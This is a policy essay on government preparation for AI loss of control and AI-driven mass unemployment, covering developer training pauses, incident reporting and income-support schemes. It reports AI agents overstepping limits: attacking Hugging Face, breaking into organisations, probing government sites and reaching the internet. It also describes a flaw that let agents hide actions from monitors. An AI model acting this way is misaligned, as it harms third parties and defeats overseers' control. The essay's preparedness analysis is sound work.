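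Legislators could also make the triggers harder to ignore by approving the money and legal powers in advance and giving an independent body the job of taking the measurement. They could have the response start automatically unless parliament votes to stop it within, say, 30 days, so that people who want to wait have to make their case in public before the deadline. Officials would still need some way to cancel a response, because the alarm may be false or the plan's assumptions may no longer hold.

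## What would preparation for loss of control and mass unemployment consist of?

A trigger helps little unless someone has prepared the response. Planners can prepare for five stages: preventing the harm, detecting it, holding the situation steady while people investigate, responding, and recovering. A sudden loss of control could pass through the middle stages in days, while mass unemployment might take 20 years, so the two plans need different people, laws and deadlines.

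### Preventing and detecting a loss of control

Nobody knows exactly which abilities or tendencies would lead an AI system to escape control. Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, therefore concentrate on what an organisation can decide, which is the setting in which it uses a system, the tools the system can reach, and the actions it may take. A hospital that wants AI to book appointments could let it read the staff rota but not change prescriptions. Organisations using AI in infrastructure, military work or AI research would also check whether a failure could spread to other systems.

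These checks don't require a probability estimate, so planners can use them under deep uncertainty. But a system with fewer permissions does less work, and competing companies will be tempted to grant more.

A gradual loss of control needs other precautions. The House of Lords Library describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI because its decisions are too fast or complex, or because they trust it too much. A ministry could list the decisions it has handed over to AI, name an official who can take each one back, and keep enough staff to do the work. Once a year, it could run a service without AI for a few days to check whether it still can.

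Detecting loss of control depends heavily on AI developers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study commissioned by the British government, found no agreement on the best warning signs and little independent checking of developers' tests. It recommended a shared definition of loss of control and protection for whistleblowers. It also recommended that governments consider making incident reports mandatory.

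The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the European Union now have incident reporting rules. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. These deadlines don't help while an incident remains undiscovered. OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so a report on the last day of a 15-day limit would have arrived 24 days after the attack began.

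### The pauses of 2026

A holding measure limits possible harm while people investigate, and they can lift it afterwards. AI companies tried several in 2026, some applied to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) and one to pretraining (the initial stage of building a model).

| Measure | What preceded it | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
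| Anthropic pauses some riskier training and outside cyber tests | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training | No single event reported |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs after a test of its defences |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended when announced | No end reported |
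| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, to January | Depends on progress in safety |

The summer pause was partial. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI then decided case by case which work could resume. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. It restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

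*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided on the September pause hours after disclosing those incidents on 25 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's later account that the pause started 11 days before 1 October, or about 20 September, before most outsiders knew there was a problem.

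During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. A pause can therefore produce the information that makes waiting worthwhile in Arrow and Fisher's sense.

The condition for ending the pause was much weaker. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and it judged its own confidence, whereas aviation regulators decide when a grounded type of aircraft may carry passengers again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described an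 internal flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI has a clearer rule for individual alerts. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

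Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra protected a different group of people. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers but doesn't stop the developer from using it internally, and the Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own tests.

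### Is six weeks enough?

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, and its chief executive said no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related work. The company presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

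In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland says many years of slowdown are necessary. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an early pause followed by negotiations for an international agreement.

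They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take and whether other countries would also slow down. Six weeks is long enough to fix many known security flaws, but very short for an open research problem such as making a system far more capable than people reliably do what they want. If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay avoids growth of about 27%. The delay covers only about 6% of a response that takes 24 months. Amodei has proposed a longer legally required wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before developers use a much more capable model to build its successors.

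### Who would take charge?

Even a prompt report helps only if someone has the power to act on it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The online essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would decide that an incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public if false messages were spreading.

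Britain has most of the necessary institutions. According to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that normally handles a subject leads the response, and the COBR Directorate coordinates the government's crisis work. The Central AI Risk Function, a team in the science ministry, works with the AI Security Institute to reduce AI risks. But Narayan identified no chain of command when answering Parliament about how departments coordinate their preparations, and instead cited research, including a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment.

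The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of communications. Some AI incidents could qualify. But British regulations would have limited effect on a system running in an American data centre, so officials would need contacts at the developer and in the American government before an incident. The government could use a review of the act to settle who could order a shutdown and on what evidence.

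*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how the federal government could detect and respond to loss of control and other AI threats, but The Future Society says no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold.

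Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests extending the crisis procedures of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, to market shocks caused by AI. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when to involve other countries. Governments could agree on such criteria in advance, though the eight steps would have to be quick to apply if damage was spreading within hours.

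Rehearsals show whether people can use a plan under pressure. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. Future exercises could usefully include a developer that doesn't know whether its own system is responsible, as happened in July.

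### Recovery planning and its limit

After a bounded incident, engineers restore services, investigators preserve evidence, and insurers or courts settle who pays. Hospitals and banks can prepare for this by practising how to work without their usual computers. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) treats resilience as a core part of national AI strategy because damaging incidents may become a persistent part of life with AI.

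None of this would restore control after a permanent loss. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience that restricts what an AI system could attack. This resilience has to be built before control is lost, so it is closer to prevention than recovery.

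A hypothetical example shows how this affects a budget. Suppose a bounded incident has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of damage, and a permanent loss has a 1% chance of doing 10,000. A recovery plan that halves the damage from the bounded incident avoids 5 units of damage on average. Prevention that cuts both probabilities by a tenth avoids 11 units, 10 of them from the permanent loss. If both cost the same, prevention is the better purchase when the chance of permanent loss is above 0.4%. A government that thinks the chance is lower could reasonably spend more on recovery.

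### Seeing mass unemployment early

Mass unemployment would leave more time to act than loss of control, but governments first need data that can distinguish AI from other causes of job losses. Anthropic's Economic Index includes some data on the tasks customers give its AI. Combining such data with payroll records would show whether jobs disappear where AI use is growing, and not only where researchers expect it to grow.

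Asking employers has been less informative. In March 2025 New York State added a question about automation to the form employers use to give notice of mass layoffs, and in the first months no company reported automation as a cause. Companies may be reluctant to blame AI, and the form doesn't cover jobs that they never advertise. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which two US senators proposed in November 2025, would require large companies to report both layoffs and positions left unfilled because of AI.

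### Existing triggers can miss a slow decline

An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit that supports incomes in a downturn without a new decision by politicians. For example, total unemployment benefit payments rise as people lose their jobs. Many stabilisers suit recessions better than slow declines.

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households once the three-month average unemployment rate rises 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, it would be four points higher after a decade without triggering the payments.

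American extended unemployment benefits have a related weakness. Under the standard rule, a state qualifies only if its rate of benefit claims is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. If the rate jumps from 4% to 6% and stays there, the state will eventually stop qualifying, though just as many people need help. For slow-onset unemployment, a government should compare employment with a fixed earlier year and adjust for population ageing.

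The thresholds in the next table are invented, but they show how a government could match its response to the three claims about AI and jobs.

| Evidence | Action | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations falls 10% behind other jobs | Wage insurance and training for those affected | Displacement |
| Employment among people aged 25–54 falls 2 points below a fixed year while output grows | Longer benefits and subsidies for shorter hours | Jobs slump |
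| Wages also fall in most occupations for three years | Lasting income support and dividends from capital | Permanent decline |

### Keeping people in work or returning them to it

Subsidies for shorter hours are the closest thing to a pause in the labour market. Employers cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing some workers, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) found that an Italian scheme saved many jobs in the short run. But when the shock lasted, the scheme kept workers in unproductive firms and slowed their movement to better ones. A government could use such a scheme while it finds out whether a slump is temporary, provided the subsidy has an end date.

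Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and find new work at a lower wage. An American programme for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker who went from $50,000 a year to $42,000 would receive $4,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme appeared to pay for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

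The results of retraining depend heavily on the programme. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018), a review of more than 200 studies of employment programmes, found average effects near zero at first but larger gains two or three years after completion. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz and colleagues, 2022) examined randomised trials of courses that select applicants carefully and train them for industries with good jobs, and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34%. Those gains may shrink if governments open the courses to people who are now rejected, or if AI also takes over the jobs people retrain for.

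Wage insurance and retraining depend on employers still wanting workers. If demand for human labor declined permanently, neither would do much, because there would be no new wage to top up and no secure occupation to train for.

### Income without work

Trials of unconditional payments give some idea of how people respond to them. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The first group was about two percentage points less likely to work and worked slightly fewer hours. This suggests that most people keep working when they receive such payments, but the participants lived in an economy that still had jobs. The trial also couldn't show how paying everyone would affect prices, wages or politics.

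The cost of income support depends on who qualifies. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million American adults would cost $3 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits. Paying $2,000 a month to five million displaced workers would cost $120 billion a year. The second policy is also easier to end after a false alarm, but officials would have to decide whose job AI had taken. Supporting everyone who is out of work while the trigger applies would be simpler.

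Broader ownership of capital would give people a share of the profits that replace wages. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found no fall in overall employment from the dividend, although more people worked part-time.

Such a fund takes a long time to build. If the United States invested $150 billion a year at a 5% return after inflation, it would have about $5 trillion after 20 years. Withdrawing 4% annually would pay each of 250 million adults about $800 a year. The government would need to start well before a permanent decline, or give the fund shares in AI companies while they were still cheap.

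AI companies have suggested similar policies. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) groups ideas by the severity of the disruption, from training grants in almost any scenario to national investment funds in the fastest-moving one. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a public wealth fund and benefits that expand automatically when measures of job displacement pass set levels. Both companies have an interest in proposals that let automation continue, which is a reason to examine who would pay for these policies, though not to reject them.

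### Where the plans help or obstruct each other

Data on how organisations use AI would help under both plans. For example, one report could show both that insurers need fewer claims staff and that nobody there can still check the system's decisions. Retaining trained staff would also help with both, since they would keep their jobs and could take over if the AI failed. But it would slow workers from moving to new industries, so governments should probably pay for it only where losing the service would be dangerous.

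Slower development gives both plans more time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to use that time to address risks including loss of control and economic disruption. But a six-week pause does almost nothing to help prepare a benefits system that takes years to introduce. A much longer pause could help workers adjust, but it could also delay the tax revenue and cheaper goods that would help support them.

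The clearest conflict between preparing for loss of control and preparing for mass unemployment concerns public ownership of AI companies. Suppose citizens own $1 trillion of AI shares and a safety pause cuts the price by 10%. They lose $100 billion, and the politicians who ordered the pause have to explain why dividends might fall. Share prices don't always fall after a delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A public fund could reduce the conflict by investing across the whole economy and basing dividends on a multi-year average.

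An official may need to stop an AI system within an hour, but decisions about taxes, benefits and working hours should have public consent. A government that used emergency powers for both could weaken the democratic control that would protect people from gradually ceding power to AI. Parliament could instead authorise short shutdowns in advance, require a parliamentary vote to extend them, and pass the unemployment measures as ordinary law before anyone needs them.
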